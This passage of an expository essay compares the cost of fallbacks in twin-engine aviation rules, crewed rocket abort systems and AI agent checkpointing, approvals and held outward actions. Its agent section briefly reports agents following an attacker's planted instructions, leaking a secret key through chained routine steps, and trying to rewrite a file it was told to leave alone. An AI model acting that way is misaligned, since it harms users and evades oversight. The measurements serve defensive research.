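| 60 minutes | 1953 | 0.25, typical of piston engines | 16 |
| 120 minutes | 1985 | 0.05, FAA target | 200 |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | 0.02, FAA target | 830 |
| 330 minutes | 2011, for some 777s | 0.004, measured on extended 777 flights up to 2006 | 11,000 |

By this measure, the risk fell each time the limit rose. Other aircraft types have since received long limits too. The A350 has an option for 300 minutes, according to Airbus' *FAA approves A350 XWB for ‘beyond 180 minutes’ ETOPS* (2016), which also mentions plans for 370. The A330neo has an option for 285 minutes, according to Airbus' *EASA certifies A330neo for “beyond 180 minutes” ETOPS* (2019). Both options correspond to about 2,000 nm.

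The formula only covers engines that fail for unrelated reasons, so it does not account for two 767 incidents in 1983. In July, an Air Canada flight lost both engines because the ground crew made a unit conversion error and loaded half the fuel it needed. Extra engines would not have helped, and the captain had to glide to a disused air base. A month later, a United Airlines crew had to shut down both overheating engines in mid-flight, and restarted them after losing about 4,900 feet.

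Lynn Helms, then head of the FAA, had a different objection. He doubted that one engine could keep the aircraft flying while also powering its electrical, hydraulic and de-icing systems. Boeing responded by adding another source of electrical power and better fire suppression in the cargo hold, which reportedly persuaded him.

The FAA therefore required much more than a low shutdown rate. Aircraft needed at least three independent generators and enough fire suppression to last for the longest diversion plus 15 minutes. An engine type normally needed 250,000 hours of service on a given aircraft type before the FAA would assess it. An airline needed a year's experience with the aircraft to use the 120-minute limit, and another year at 120 minutes to use 180. Maintenance rules also restrict doing the same work on both engines at once, so that one mechanic's mistake is less likely to disable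 both. If the shutdown rate of the worldwide fleet rises too far, the FAA can order repairs or withdraw the approval. For limits beyond 240 minutes, Boeing's *ETOPS* (2018) lists two years of operating experience, at least one of them at 240 minutes.

Waiting for this experience was expensive for airlines and manufacturers. Qantas chose a General Electric engine over one from Pratt & Whitney because the Pratt & Whitney engine had not yet flown enough hours to qualify. Boeing feared the same problem with the 777 and persuaded the FAA to accept tests in place of service experience. Boeing ran an engine through 3,000 simulated flights and flew eight 180-minute diversions on one engine. The programme added nine months to approval, and Boeing spent $370 million on a laboratory to test the aircraft's systems.

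Some pilots objected that no test could replace everyday use. The FAA approved 180 minutes from the start, but European regulators at first allowed only 120, and United voluntarily kept to the lower limit for its first few months with the aircraft.

Airlines recovered some of the money they spent on reliability by avoiding engine shutdowns. At a 1991 seminar, airline staff estimated that an engine shutdown in flight cost $850,000 on average, while an industry study put an airline's average annual profit per aircraft at about $639,000. United adopted some of the same maintenance practices for its four-engine 747s, although it wasn't required to, and had far fewer shutdowns.

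### The safety record

By 2007, airlines had made more than 5.5 million extended flights with twin-engine jets, and Ekstrand and colleagues report no landing accident after a long diversion. By 2011, Boeing's twins alone had made more than 7 million, according to AIN. The longest passenger diversion that DeSantis describes was in 2003, when a United 777 lost an engine over the Pacific and flew for 177 minutes on the other before landing safely at Kona, Hawaii. Honolulu was closer, but the crew preferred the weather at Kona. A longer diversion limit can help in such cases by letting airlines plan for better airports farther away.

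The millions of flights are good evidence that engines seldom fail far from land. They are weaker evidence of how safe a long diversion is, because so few flights have needed one. In Boeing's data on the 777, only seven engines shut down in the remote part of a flight in almost 11 years. The limits also rose in stages, so most of these flights flew under limits of 180 minutes or less, and the record up to 2011 includes almost no experience with the 330-minute limit.

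DeSantis concludes that no extended flight has been lost to a danger the rules were meant to address, but this depends on how one classifies a few accidents. In 2008, a British Airways 777 lost power in both engines and crashed just short of the runway at Heathrow because ice had blocked its fuel flow. DeSantis leaves it out because it happened during landing, close to an airport. But the same fault over the ocean could have left the crew without a fallback under any of these limits, including the original 60 minutes, because an airliner without engine power can glide only a small part of the distance that limit allows.

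The FAA reports that engine shutdown rates fell by more than half between the 1980s and 2004. The rules probably contributed, since they made manufacturers find and fix the causes of shutdowns, but engines were improving anyway, and the record doesn't show how much of the drop was due to the rules.

The rules also don't guarantee a fallback at every moment. Before take-off, the forecast at each diversion airport has to be better than the normal minimum for landing, which leaves a margin in case the weather gets worse. The crew checks again before entering the remote part of the route. If the weather then closes one of these airports, the FAA doesn't require the aircraft to turn back. The crew may return, choose another airport or continue, whichever they judge safest.

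## What abort coverage costs a crewed rocket

If a crewed rocket fails on its way to orbit, the capsule has to get away from it and then survive the fall. *Abort coverage* is the share of the ascent during which the crew could survive a failure. Providing it reduces the rocket's performance in two main ways. The rocket has to lift an escape system, and it may have to follow a less efficient path so that the capsule never falls back too steeply.

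In April 2026, NASA launched four astronauts towards the Moon on Artemis II. The rocket and spacecraft together weighed about 6 million pounds (2,700 tonnes), according to Space Foundation's *How the Artemis II Mission Lifted 6 Million Pounds into Space* (2026). A tower on top of the crew's capsule, Orion, held solid-fuel motors that could pull the capsule away in an emergency. NASA (2015) lists the tower for this flight at 7.7 tonnes, and NASA's *Orion by the Numbers* (2023) lists the capsule at 10.4 tonnes. The tower's weight was about three quarters of the capsule's, but only about 0.3% of the total.

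### Why a tower costs less payload than it weighs

A rocket stage that starts its burn with a total mass of $m_0$ and ends it with a mass of $m_1$ gains a speed of

$$\Delta v = g\,I_{sp}\,\ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}.$$

Here $g$ is 9.81 m/s², and $I_{sp}$ is the specific impulse, which measures engine efficiency in seconds. An extra tonne barely changes the ratio $m_0/m_1$ while the rocket still weighs hundreds of tonnes, but changes it much more near the end of the ascent, when little of the rocket is left.

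Consider a two-stage rocket carrying a 20 t payload. The first stage has 400 t of propellant, weighs 30 t empty and has a specific impulse of 300 seconds. The second has 90 t of propellant, weighs 8 t empty and has a specific impulse of 350 seconds. The first burn reduces the total mass from 548 to 148 t and adds about 3,850 m/s. The rocket then drops the empty first stage. The second burn reduces the mass from 118 to 28 t and adds about 4,940 m/s. Suppose the total, 8,790 m/s, is just enough to reach orbit.

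Adding a 7 t tower that is dropped when the stages separate leaves the rocket about 99 m/s short of reaching orbit with the same payload. Each tonne removed from the payload adds about 110 m/s, because the payload stays on board through both burns. Removing 0.9 t is thus enough to reach orbit again.

| When the rocket drops the 7 t tower | Payload it can carry | Payload lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
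| No tower | 20.0 t | |
| When the stages separate | 19.1 t | 0.9 t |
| After a tenth of the second stage's propellant | 18.95 t | 1.05 t |
| After half of the second stage's propellant | 18.0 t | 2.0 t |
| Never | 13.0 t | 7.0 t |

The escape tower reduces payload by about 13% of the tower's weight if the rocket drops it at staging, and by its full weight if the rocket carries it to orbit.

### The towers on Apollo and Orion

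NASA's *Launch Escape Subsystem* gives the Apollo tower's weight as about 8,000 pounds, or 3.6 t. More than half of that was the main escape motor, which burned for 3.2 seconds and could carry the capsule a mile from the rocket. On the Saturn V, the crew dropped the tower at a height of about 90 km, about 30 seconds after the second stage ignited. By the example's ratio, carrying the tower that far would have reduced the payload by about half a tonne. The actual reduction was probably smaller, since the Saturn V still had most of its second stage and all of its third to burn when the tower was dropped.

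In *Integrated Flight Performance Analysis of a Launch Abort System Concept*, Tartabini calculated how a rocket's payload depends on when it drops Orion's escape tower. The study assumed a 6.4 t tower on Ares I, which NASA later cancelled. The rocket's solid-fuel first stage couldn't be shut down once lit, so the crew needed a powerful escape motor until that stage burned out. In the basic plan, the rocket dropped the tower 30 seconds after the second-stage engine reached full thrust. Dropping it 20 seconds earlier or later changed the payload by only about 70 to 90 kg, but keeping it much longer reduced the payload much more.

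A short delay in jettisoning the tower can therefore add abort coverage with little loss of performance. Tartabini suggests that keeping the tower for another 20 to 30 seconds would let the crew escape using either the tower or the spacecraft's own engine for roughly the first minute of the second-stage burn. The spacecraft's engine accelerates them much less violently.

The tower became much heavier as the design developed. It was planned at 4.2 t in *Launch Vehicles and Earth Departure Stages*, part of a 2005 NASA study. It weighed 6.4 t in Tartabini's design and 7.7 t on Artemis II. The capsule also grew between the last two designs, and the tower stayed at about 74% of the capsule's weight. At that ratio, each extra tonne of capsule needs about three quarters of a tonne more tower.

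Engineers looked for ways to recover some of this lost performance. On a normal flight, the rocket discards the main escape motor with all its fuel unused. *Launch Abort Systems Overview* (McGowan, 2010) reports that firing the motor to help the rocket climb could in theory have added about 450 kg of payload, but the structure needed to withstand its pull on the capsule from above would have weighed more than the gain. A set of smaller motors, fired one after another, could have added about 300 kg, but engineers worried about the effect on the fuel supply to the second-stage engine. Motors mounted lower down, to push the capsule instead of pulling it, had more drag, which reduced payload by about 160 kg, and NASA chose the tower.

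### Coverage after the tower is gone

Once the escape tower is gone, the crew has to escape using the spacecraft's own engine. This requires less thrust because the rocket's liquid-fuel engine can be shut down first. In *Crew Exploration Vehicle Service Module Ascent Abort Coverage*, Tedesco, Evans and colleagues worked out what such an escape would require for Orion flights to the International Space Station on Ares I.

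Cold water and rough seas in the North Atlantic could kill a crew before rescuers arrived, so the capsule had to come down within 150 nautical miles of St. John's in Newfoundland or Shannon in Ireland, or farther west along the American coast. For most of the second-stage burn, a capsule whose rocket failed would fall into the western Atlantic. About 550 seconds after launch, it would be going fast enough to reach Ireland by firing its engine, and about 20 seconds later it could continue into orbit.

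For a few seconds, the capsule would be going too fast to come down near Newfoundland but could not yet reach Ireland. Tedesco and colleagues closed this gap by adding a manoeuvre in which the spacecraft fires its engine to slow itself and shorten its fall. With the planned engine, the two options then overlapped by nearly four seconds. With a weaker engine left over from the Shuttle programme, a gap of about one second remained, which they closed by extending the rescuers' range to 200 nautical miles.

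The fallback also needed propellant. A space station flight required about 2.1 t, but the designers first loaded 3.6 t so that the spacecraft could reach Ireland after a failure earlier in the ascent. They later found that 3.2 t gave the earliest coverage, presumably because a lighter spacecraft accelerates faster. That still left up to 1.1 t for aborts, all of which the rocket had to carry to orbit. By the ratio in the example, Tartabini's 6.4 t tower reduced payload by slightly less than 1.1 t.

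Even this coverage did not guarantee a successful abort after every failure. Tedesco and colleagues set the limits of each abort option so that about 95% of simulated aborts at the limit would succeed. They also assumed that the engine had simply stopped, leaving the rocket flying straight.

### Black zones and the price of a flatter path

A crew can escape a failed rocket in their capsule and still die on the way down. In *Black Zones*, Hale (2008), who had managed NASA's Shuttle programme, calls a part of the ascent a *black zone* if an engine shutdown there would lead to a fall whose heat or structural loads the capsule could not survive.

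Rockets that launch satellites usually climb steeply first and gain most of their horizontal speed later, above nearly all the air. This *lofted* path also suits a weak upper stage, which needs time to accelerate before it starts to fall back. If the rocket fails, the satellite is lost on any path, so the designer doesn't need to consider how it would come down.

For a capsule, the angle matters a great deal. If it produces no lift, its peak deceleration on re-entry is roughly

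$$a_{\max}=\frac{v^2\sin\gamma}{2eH},$$

where $v$ is its speed when it meets the thicker air, $\gamma$ is the angle of its path below the horizontal, $e$ is about 2.72, and $H$ is about 7.2 km, the height over which the air becomes $e$ times thinner. A steep fall brings the capsule into dense air before the thin air above has slowed it much.

Suppose the engines fail when a capsule is flying level at 4.3 km/s, a little over half of orbital speed. From an altitude of 120 km, it falls into the thicker air at about 80 km on a path about 10° below the horizontal, and its deceleration peaks at about 8 g, or eight times the acceleration of gravity. From 200 km, it falls for longer, comes in at about 16° and reaches about 15 g. Tedesco and colleagues used 11 g as a cautious limit in some of their calculations. A capsule that produces lift can soften its re-entry, but only if it is under control.

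One crew has survived such a fall. On 5 April 1975, the Soviet spacecraft later known as Soyuz 18A was travelling at about 10,000 mph when its rocket's spent second stage failed to separate. Vasili Lazarev and Oleg Makarov endured up to 21 g, compared with about 5 g on a normal return. Hale also reports that, after newer computer analysis, many analysts concluded that the Apollo launches to the Moon had not avoided every black zone.

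A flatter ascent can remove black zones, but the rocket then carries less mass to orbit. Patton and Barr's *Atlas and Delta Capabilities to Launch Crew to Low Earth Orbit* gives figures for two existing rockets. For a Delta IV Heavy carrying Orion to the space station, avoiding black zones reduced capacity by about 1 t and left 4.8 t to spare. An Atlas V 402 with a smaller capsule could lift 11.18 t whether or not black zones were allowed, because its best path already kept every abort survivable.

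Patton and Barr worked for United Launch Alliance, which made both rockets and wanted to launch crews on them. NASA's 2005 study was less favourable. It found that, with single-engine upper stages, heavy versions of both rockets flew paths so lofted that some aborts could exceed the crew's limits. Flattening those paths would take more thrust, and the rockets were already 2.6 t and 5 t short of the performance needed for space station flights.

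Capsule weight explains much of the disagreement. NASASpaceflight's *Human Rated Atlas V for Bigelow Space Station details emerge* (2007) notes that the capsule in NASA's study weighed more than twice as much as the one proposed for the smaller Atlas. The lighter capsule left enough spare performance to remove every black zone.

Adding an engine for more thrust can also make a failure more likely. The Atlas V 402 has two upper-stage engines, while the otherwise similar 401 has one. The second engine makes it easier to fly a flatter path, but Patton and Barr estimate that the 402 would fail on one launch in 170, compared with one in 250 for the 401. A designer who adds an engine to make failures survivable has to count the extra failures against that benefit.

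### What the Shuttle gave up

The Space Shuttle had no escape tower, so NASA planned to save the crew by landing the whole vehicle on a runway. If one of the three main engines shut down without damaging anything else, the Shuttle could return to the launch site, cross the Atlantic to Spain or France, or continue to orbit, depending on when the engine stopped. Before the first flight, the astronaut John Young wrote that a return to the launch site required "continuous miracles interspersed by Acts of God". By 2008, Hale was confident that the abort options worked.

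This coverage applied to a narrow set of failures. If two engines stopped, many paths home would have overheated or broken the Shuttle. If all three stopped, the black zones grew very large. If one of the solid boosters failed, the crew could not escape. The first four flights carried ejection seats, but below a certain height the parachutes could not open in time, and above about 80,000 feet air friction would have melted the helmets' faceplates. In the roughly 80 seconds between those limits, the crew would have fallen past the boosters' exhaust.

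Even the standard Shuttle path was flatter than that of a satellite launcher. After a booster leak destroyed Challenger in 1986, NASA flew the next mission on an even flatter, "abort-shaped" path. Hale writes that this path lost too much performance to keep using, and that every later flight went back to the standard one. He gives no figure for the loss, so readers can't check this insider's judgement against payload numbers. Still, his account shows engineers tightening the abort requirement after an accident, then loosening it because it reduced performance too much. The flatter path would not have saved the Challenger crew, because it made engine shutdowns more survivable but did nothing about a failing booster.

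NASA also studied real escape systems for the Shuttle, such as a capsule in the cargo bay or rockets that would pull the crew cabin free, but kept flying it without one. The best designs were so heavy that, with the ballast needed to rebalance the vehicle, they would have left no capacity for payload. Hale adds that they would have been enormously expensive to develop and less reliable than NASA wanted.

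The Shuttle carried its crew and up to 30 tons of cargo together. In the plan for Ares and Orion, NASA put the cargo on a separate rocket so that the escape system only had to save a small capsule. This added an operation to every mission, because the crew had to meet its cargo in orbit before it could do any work.

### What crews get in return

McGowan puts the historical reliability of launchers at about 90%, and about 99% for those built to carry people. NASA's goal for the escape system was to save the crew in nine out of ten failures during ascent. At those rates, about ten in 1,000 crewed launches would fail, and the escape system would save nine of the ten crews. The chance of losing a crew on any one launch would fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000.

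With four people on board, the escape system saves an average of 0.036 lives per launch, or one life every 28 launches. If the hardware and the lost payload together cost $10 million per flight, the operator pays about $280 million for each life saved. That figure would be $28 million for a rocket that failed once in ten launches and $2.8 billion for one that failed once in 1,000. These sums leave out the other consequences of losing a crew, such as the grounding of the Shuttle for more than two and a half years after Challenger.

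The nine-in-ten figure is a design goal, which Patton and Barr assume when they calculate the risk to crews. NASA's 2005 study implies somewhat lower survival rates. NASA estimated that the rocket it recommended, with a solid-fuel first stage, would fail on one launch in 460 and kill the crew on one in 2,021, which implies that the crew would survive about 77% of failures. For a version of the Delta IV with a new upper stage, the estimates were one in 172 and one in 1,100, which implies 84%. The recommended rocket was safer overall because NASA expected it to fail less often, although the crew would be less likely to survive a failure.

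Crews have seldom needed an escape system, and the first rescue nearly failed. On 26 September 1983, a valve on the Soyuz T-10-1 rocket spilled fuel onto the launch pad 90 seconds before the scheduled lift-off, and the fuel caught fire. The flames burned through the wiring that should have triggered the escape system automatically. The crew, Vladimir Titov and Gennady Strekalov, tried to fire it themselves but couldn't. Mission control fired it 10 seconds after the flames appeared, when the rocket was already leaning 20 degrees, and both men survived.

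In October 2018, another Soyuz rocket failed about two minutes after launch, when one of its side boosters struck the core. The rocket had already dropped its escape tower, but a second set of escape motors, mounted on the shroud around the spacecraft for use at higher altitudes, pulled the capsule clear. Aleksey Ovchinin and Nick Hague landed safely. Without those motors, the crew would have had a much weaker fallback.

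Two rescues are too few to test a success rate of 90%, so engineers rely heavily on simulation. Aubuchon's *Full-Envelope Launch Abort System Performance Analysis Methodology* describes nearly 200,000 simulated Orion aborts, spread over the 243 seconds before the rocket drops its tower. Engineers had previously tested only a few moments, such as when the rocket passes the speed of sound and when air pressure on it is greatest, and the fallback had looked sound at each of them. The new simulations showed that the capsule was most likely to tumble out of control between those two moments, about 65 seconds after launch.

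Over the whole period, the capsule avoided tumbling in 99.92% of the simulations. But an abort can fail in other ways. McGowan says the crew needs at least one second of warning to outrun the blast from an exploding rocket, and at low speed no amount of extra thrust can replace that warning. Hale adds that a capsule leaving the pad could hit the launch tower or come down on the beach, although engineers had designed the Apollo capsule to land only in water. A violently spinning rocket would probably overwhelm any escape system yet built.

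### What current vehicles accept

Orion still uses a tower and drops it during the ascent. SpaceX's Crew Dragon, which has carried astronauts since 2020, has escape engines built into the capsule and carries them to orbit. By the example's figures, a tonne of escape equipment on Dragon reduces payload nearly eight times as much as a tonne in a tower dropped at staging. In return, the crew has the same escape engines available throughout the ascent, the rocket has no tower that could fail to separate, and SpaceX recovers the engines after each flight.

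SpaceX has designed its much larger Starship, which it also intends to use for people, without a separate escape system. The upper stage is the spacecraft, so a failure of its engines or tanks could leave the crew with nothing to escape in. The company has said it will first fly many missions without people, which would build a reliability record before a crew flies without an escape system. Aviation regulators similarly require a reliability record before they approve longer diversion times.

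Patton and Barr calculate that 100 launches without a failure demonstrate a reliability of only about 97%, at 95% confidence. With an escape system that works nine times out of ten, those launches would support a crew survival rate of 99.7%. A rocket without an escape system would need about 1,000 launches in a row without a failure to support the same rate.

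## What recoverable endpoints cost AI agents in measured systems

An AI agent's fallback mostly takes up storage, whereas a crewed rocket's adds weight. An agent works in a loop. A language model reads its context, the record of the task so far, and chooses a tool call, such as opening a file, running a command or sending an email. A program carries out the call and adds the result to the context, and the model chooses again. A segment may be one call or a longer stretch of work.

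### What an agent has to be able to undo

By the middle of a task, an agent may have changed its context, the computer it works on and the world outside that computer. Cutting back the context is easy. Restoring the computer requires a snapshot of its files and running programs. Nobody can take a snapshot of the outside world, so the system has to either delay an outward action until a check passes or have another action ready to compensate for it.

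*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car and then emails a confirmation. The paper's software lets the reservations go through at once because it can cancel them later. Nobody can unsend an email, so the software holds it and reports to the agent that it is queued. If one reservation fails, the software cancels the others and discards the email. If they all succeed, it sends the email. Until then, the agent can still back out, though it may have to pay cancellation fees.

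Exact undo requires more than a cancellation. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions: someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent already has permission to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. An audit log can meet the first condition without meeting the other two. Deleting a public post fails the third because people may have read it.

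Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, from R0 for reading to R4 for the least reversible actions. R1 requires exact restoration. R2 allows a small difference that the operator accepts, such as an empty internal table left in a database. Sending content to outsiders is always R4, even if the agent can delete its own copy of the message.

### How often the rule binds

The cost of the rule depends on how often the agent has to do something that it can't take back.

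According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls appeared irreversible. The calls came from other companies' software that uses Anthropic's models. Waghmare and Sufi counted tools instead of calls. Their registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. They put 115 of the tools in class R4, which is 21.5% of the total and 57% of the 203 tools that do more than read.

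The two figures can differ this much because agents use some tools far more than others. Suppose an agent has ten tools, and only the one that sends email is irreversible. If two of its 250 calls during a task send email, 10% of its tools are irreversible but only 0.8% of its calls are. Anthropic's sampling lowers the share further because it picked individual calls at random, so a long coding run with hundreds of file edits counts for much more than a short task with one payment. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering. In the registry, a tool that nobody uses counts as much as a popular one. Each tool also starts with the class of its broadest possible effect, and only a specific rule for a safer use can lower that class.

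A small share of irreversible calls can still affect many tasks. If every call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about 27% of 40-call tasks would include at least one. The real share of tasks is probably lower, since irreversible calls are likely to cluster in certain kinds of work.

Both figures are uncertain because Anthropic's own model, Claude, labelled the calls, and Anthropic could analyse them only individually, not as whole runs. Anthropic also couldn't distinguish real actions from tests, so some of the 8,000 may have affected no one.

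Waghmare and Sufi drafted the registry with AI assistance, and Sufi then rated 148 of its tools. Only 75 of those ratings matched the registry, while 67 put the tool in a less reversible class and six in a more reversible one. The review was hardly independent, because for 139 of the tools Sufi approved ratings that an AI had proposed. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as an effect. The registry leaves out notifications that are sent automatically when an agent changes a record, but a stricter reader would treat them as messages that nobody can take back, which would make the 21.5% too low.

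These labels determine how often an agent has to stop. Many toolmakers attach hints to their tools, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into classes for 481 tools, and 118 of those classes differed from the registry's. If an operator required approval for R2 and above, using the hints instead of the registry would remove the approval step from 20 tools and add it to 41.

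### Saving and restoring the agent's computer

An agent usually works in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment with its own files and running programs. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) explain in *DeltaBox* why a snapshot has to cover both. Restoring only the files leaves a running program with file contents in memory that no longer exist on disk, while restoring only the program leaves it working with files that have changed since the snapshot.

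Copying a sandbox's entire state is slow. Dong and colleagues measured two existing sandboxes. One took 840 milliseconds to save a checkpoint and 644 to restore one, while the other took 1,072 and 425. A simpler method, which copies the files back, restarts the agent and repeats its earlier actions, took 14.2 seconds per restore.

Most of that copying is unnecessary. In the DeltaBox measurements, an average step changed about 12% of the program's memory and 0.005% of the file data, so DeltaBox saves only the changes. For files, it freezes the layer that holds the latest edits and puts an empty layer on top for new ones. To go back, it switches to an older set of layers. For running programs, it keeps a frozen copy of the process and starts a new process from it when needed, without copying the memory.

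DeltaBox takes 10.83 milliseconds to make a checkpoint, but it does this while the language model is computing its next action, so the agent doesn't wait. Going back to a checkpoint takes 1.86 milliseconds on average, or 9.29 if the system has cleared the frozen copy from memory and has to load the state from disk.

Dong and colleagues compared DeltaBox with older methods of saving and restoring, using agents that tried to fix software bugs by testing many possible repairs and backtracking constantly. Saving and restoring took 39 to 51% of the total time with the older methods and 1 to 2% with DeltaBox. An agent that works straight through a task restores far less often, so it would lose less time with the older methods and gain less from DeltaBox.

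### Holding back outward actions

Atomix groups the actions that must succeed or fail together. When a group is complete, Atomix waits for earlier work on the same resource, such as a hotel booking, to finish and checks whether the information the agent relied on has since changed. It releases the emails and other actions it has been holding only after both steps.

Atomix's bookkeeping takes almost no time. Mohammadi and colleagues measured 0.8 microseconds per step without Atomix and 7.7 with it. Even a quick tool call of 50 milliseconds takes more than 6,000 times as long. Simulated customer-service tasks took 164 seconds with Atomix and 171 without it, so any slowdown was too small to detect.

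They then tried to make agents send emails that should not have been sent. In each of 500 trials, something went wrong before the end, such as a tool failing or the agent dropping the plan the email was part of.

| Method | Wrong emails sent, out of 500 |
| --- | --- |
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensating afterwards | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and replaying | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email tool mislabelled | 300 |

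Every method also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. Restoring a checkpoint failed in 200 trials because the agent repeated its calls after going back and sent the message again. Good snapshots therefore give no protection if messages can be sent before the check. The last row shows how much depends on correct labels. Atomix can't recognise an irreversible action by itself, so a developer has to describe each tool in about 17 lines of code, or about 340 lines for the 20 tools in the prototype. Two other designs also let no wrong emails through but needed about 30 and 50 lines per tool.

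When several agents share the same resources, a careless design can make them wait for each other. Mohammadi and colleagues ran 64 agents on separate orders with a single shared lock, and each task waited 2.4 seconds on average. Atomix tracks each order separately, and its agents didn't wait at all.

An agent can't get a reply to an email while the system is holding it, and the timings don't account for this drawback. If the next step depends on the reply, the segment has to end there, and the system has to run its check and send the email before the agent can continue.

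*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a whole task. The system makes the agent's file changes in a shadow copy, collects its outgoing actions in an outbox, and checks everything together before any of it takes effect. This can reveal problems that no single step shows. For example, an agent could leak a secret key by reading a log that contains it, summarising the log, and preparing a chat message based on the summary, even though each step looks routine.

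Chen and colleagues built 45 workflows that each contained a danger of this kind. A plain agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Cordon caught them all in time, while adapted versions of existing defences caught 14.

| Mode | Mean time per workflow | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain agent | 25.55 s | |
| Cordon, approver accepts every request | 31.35 s | +22.7% |
| Cordon, approver accepts some requests | 31.12 s | +21.8% |
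| Cordon, approver rejects risky requests | 23.64 s | −7.5% |

Excluding time spent waiting for approval, Cordon's runs took 24.6 to 27.9% less time than the plain agent's because the agents did less work. Over the 45 workflows, the plain agent made 162 model calls, while agents using Cordon made between 119 and 127. Chen and colleagues attribute this to Cordon cutting dangerous runs short, while the plain agent went on to build and run its harmful commands. Rejections can't be the whole explanation, though, because the calls fell furthest when the approver accepted everything.

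Ordinary work contains few dangerous runs to cut short, so it probably wouldn't get this saving. Cordon's checks and bookkeeping made up 22 to 23% of the running time, again excluding approval waits. If an ordinary task needed as many model calls with Cordon as without it, and the checks kept the same share of the time, it would take roughly 30% longer. Chen and colleagues ran Cordon on two sets of ordinary tasks, but they measured success, not speed. The success rate was 90% with Cordon and 87.5% without it on one set, and 100% either way on the other.

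Cordon also rolled back quickly. In 15 trials where an agent had made a deliberate mess, the median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could continue its task every time. Restoring the files with Git, the usual version-control program, took 11 milliseconds and typically left 73 differences behind, and the agent could not continue in any trial. But Cordon had done much of its work before the rollback. Its median time for the failed step, the rollback and the check afterwards was 179 milliseconds, compared with about 100 for Git.

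### What approvals add

Suppose an agent takes 40 steps of 20 seconds each, so a run lasts 800 seconds. Saving a snapshot at every step, at 0.05 seconds each, adds 2 seconds, or 0.25%. A single 10-minute wait for someone to approve an action would add 75%.

The number of approvals a run needs depends on the policy. Waghmare and Sufi took recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, and counted the calls for which their software would have requested a person's approval first. The runs covered two collections of simulated office and customer-service tasks. In 1,209 runs without an attack, the agent made 8,761 calls, and the software would have requested approval for 1,904 of them, or 22%. That is about 1.6 requests per run.

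This share is far above Anthropic's 0.8% partly because the policy covers everything from R2 upwards, including actions that the operator could compensate for. It also covers reading a web page once the agent has seen private data, since the request could leak that data. The classification did not reduce interruptions. A crude policy of asking before every change would have produced 1,895 requests, nine fewer than this policy did.

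In 29 runs where the agent followed an attacker's planted instructions, the finer policy would have stopped the harmful action every time, compared with 18 times for the crude policy. The finer policy caught the other 11 because it treated web pages as a possible leak.

If 22% of calls needed approval, the 40-step run would stop 8.7 times on average. The delay depends on how quickly someone answers. In the Cordon tests, the difference between the times with and without waiting comes to 12 to 13 seconds per approval when the approver accepted every request, and about 6 seconds when the approver rejected risky ones.

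| Added to an 800-second run | Extra time | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 snapshots of 0.05 s | 2 s | 0.25% |
| 40 snapshots of 1.07 s, as in the slowest sandbox above | 43 s | 5.4% |
| 8.7 approvals of 12 s | 104 s | 13% |
| 0.32 approvals of 10 minutes | 192 s | 24% |
| 1 approval of 10 minutes | 600 s | 75% |
| 8.7 approvals of 10 minutes | 5,220 s | 650% |

In the row with 0.32 approvals, a person would have to approve only the 0.8% of calls that appear irreversible. Most runs would then have no wait, and a few would have a long one. In this example, making snapshots 20 times faster saves 41 seconds, while requiring approval for 0.8% of calls instead of 22% saves well over an hour if each approval takes 10 minutes.

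An operator can also batch the approval requests. If the system holds all outward actions until the end of the run, one person can review them together, which reduces 8.7 waits to one. This works only if no later step needs the result of a held action. Alternatively, operators can let the agent run without asking for approval, as Anthropic found many experienced users do.

### Going back, reviewing and blocking

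The measurements so far show the performance cost of a fallback but little about whether it helps an agent finish its work. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 82 long engineering tasks, each with a hidden list of 5 to 12 requirements. Whenever the agent submitted its work, an automatic checker reported the first failed requirement to it. A run ended when the agent met every requirement or failed the same one five times in a row.

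AgentRewind saves the context and files before each model decision. The agent can return to any of these checkpoints with a note about what went wrong. Zhuang and colleagues compared AgentRewind with three other approaches, using two OpenAI models.

| What the agent does after a failure | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carries on from where it is | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Starts again from the beginning, with notes | 78.0% | 43.1% |
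| Carries on, with a review of every action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Returns to a checkpoint of its choice | 87.8% | 51.2% |

In one task, an agent had to repair a software library and build a catalogue of image files, six of which were deliberately damaged and had to stay that way. A wrong setting made the catalogue program overwrite the six files with valid images. The agent that carried on made new damaged files, but they didn't match the originals, and it met nine of the ten requirements. The agent that started again got the originals back but lost its finished repairs each time, and hadn't succeeded after 26 restarts. The agent with checkpoints returned to the moment before it ran the catalogue program, kept its repairs, changed the setting and met all ten requirements.

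Both parts of the checkpoint, the context and the files, matter. When Zhuang and colleagues restored the context but not the files, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 43.9% of tasks, which is worse than never going back. It succeeded in 65.9% when they restored the files but not the context.

As the first section showed, adding a constraint can't improve the best single plan. The checkpoints here don't add one, since the agent can still take any action inside the sandbox. They improve the whole run by letting the agent undo its mistakes. But the tests suited this method. The agent got a signal from the checker when it had failed, which often doesn't happen in real work, and runs had no limit on time or on how much text the model could process. On another set of tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0, checkpoints raised success from 78.7% to 83.1%, a much smaller gain.

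The poor result for reviewing every action is weak evidence about human review, because the reviewer was a small language model. It judged each action safe or unsafe, and the system also blocked the action if the reviewer crashed or gave an unreadable answer. Some of the blocks were correct, including one that stopped the agent from rewriting a reference file it had been instructed to leave alone. The blocks nearly halved GPT-5.4's success rate but made little difference to that of the weaker GPT-5.4 mini.

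In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to the strict rule. Before a call that would change anything, their program looks for a series of calls that would undo it, using a handwritten list of which tools reverse which. It scores each undo step from 0 to 1 by how fully the step restores the earlier state. The program blocks the call if no such series exists or if any step scores below 0.8.

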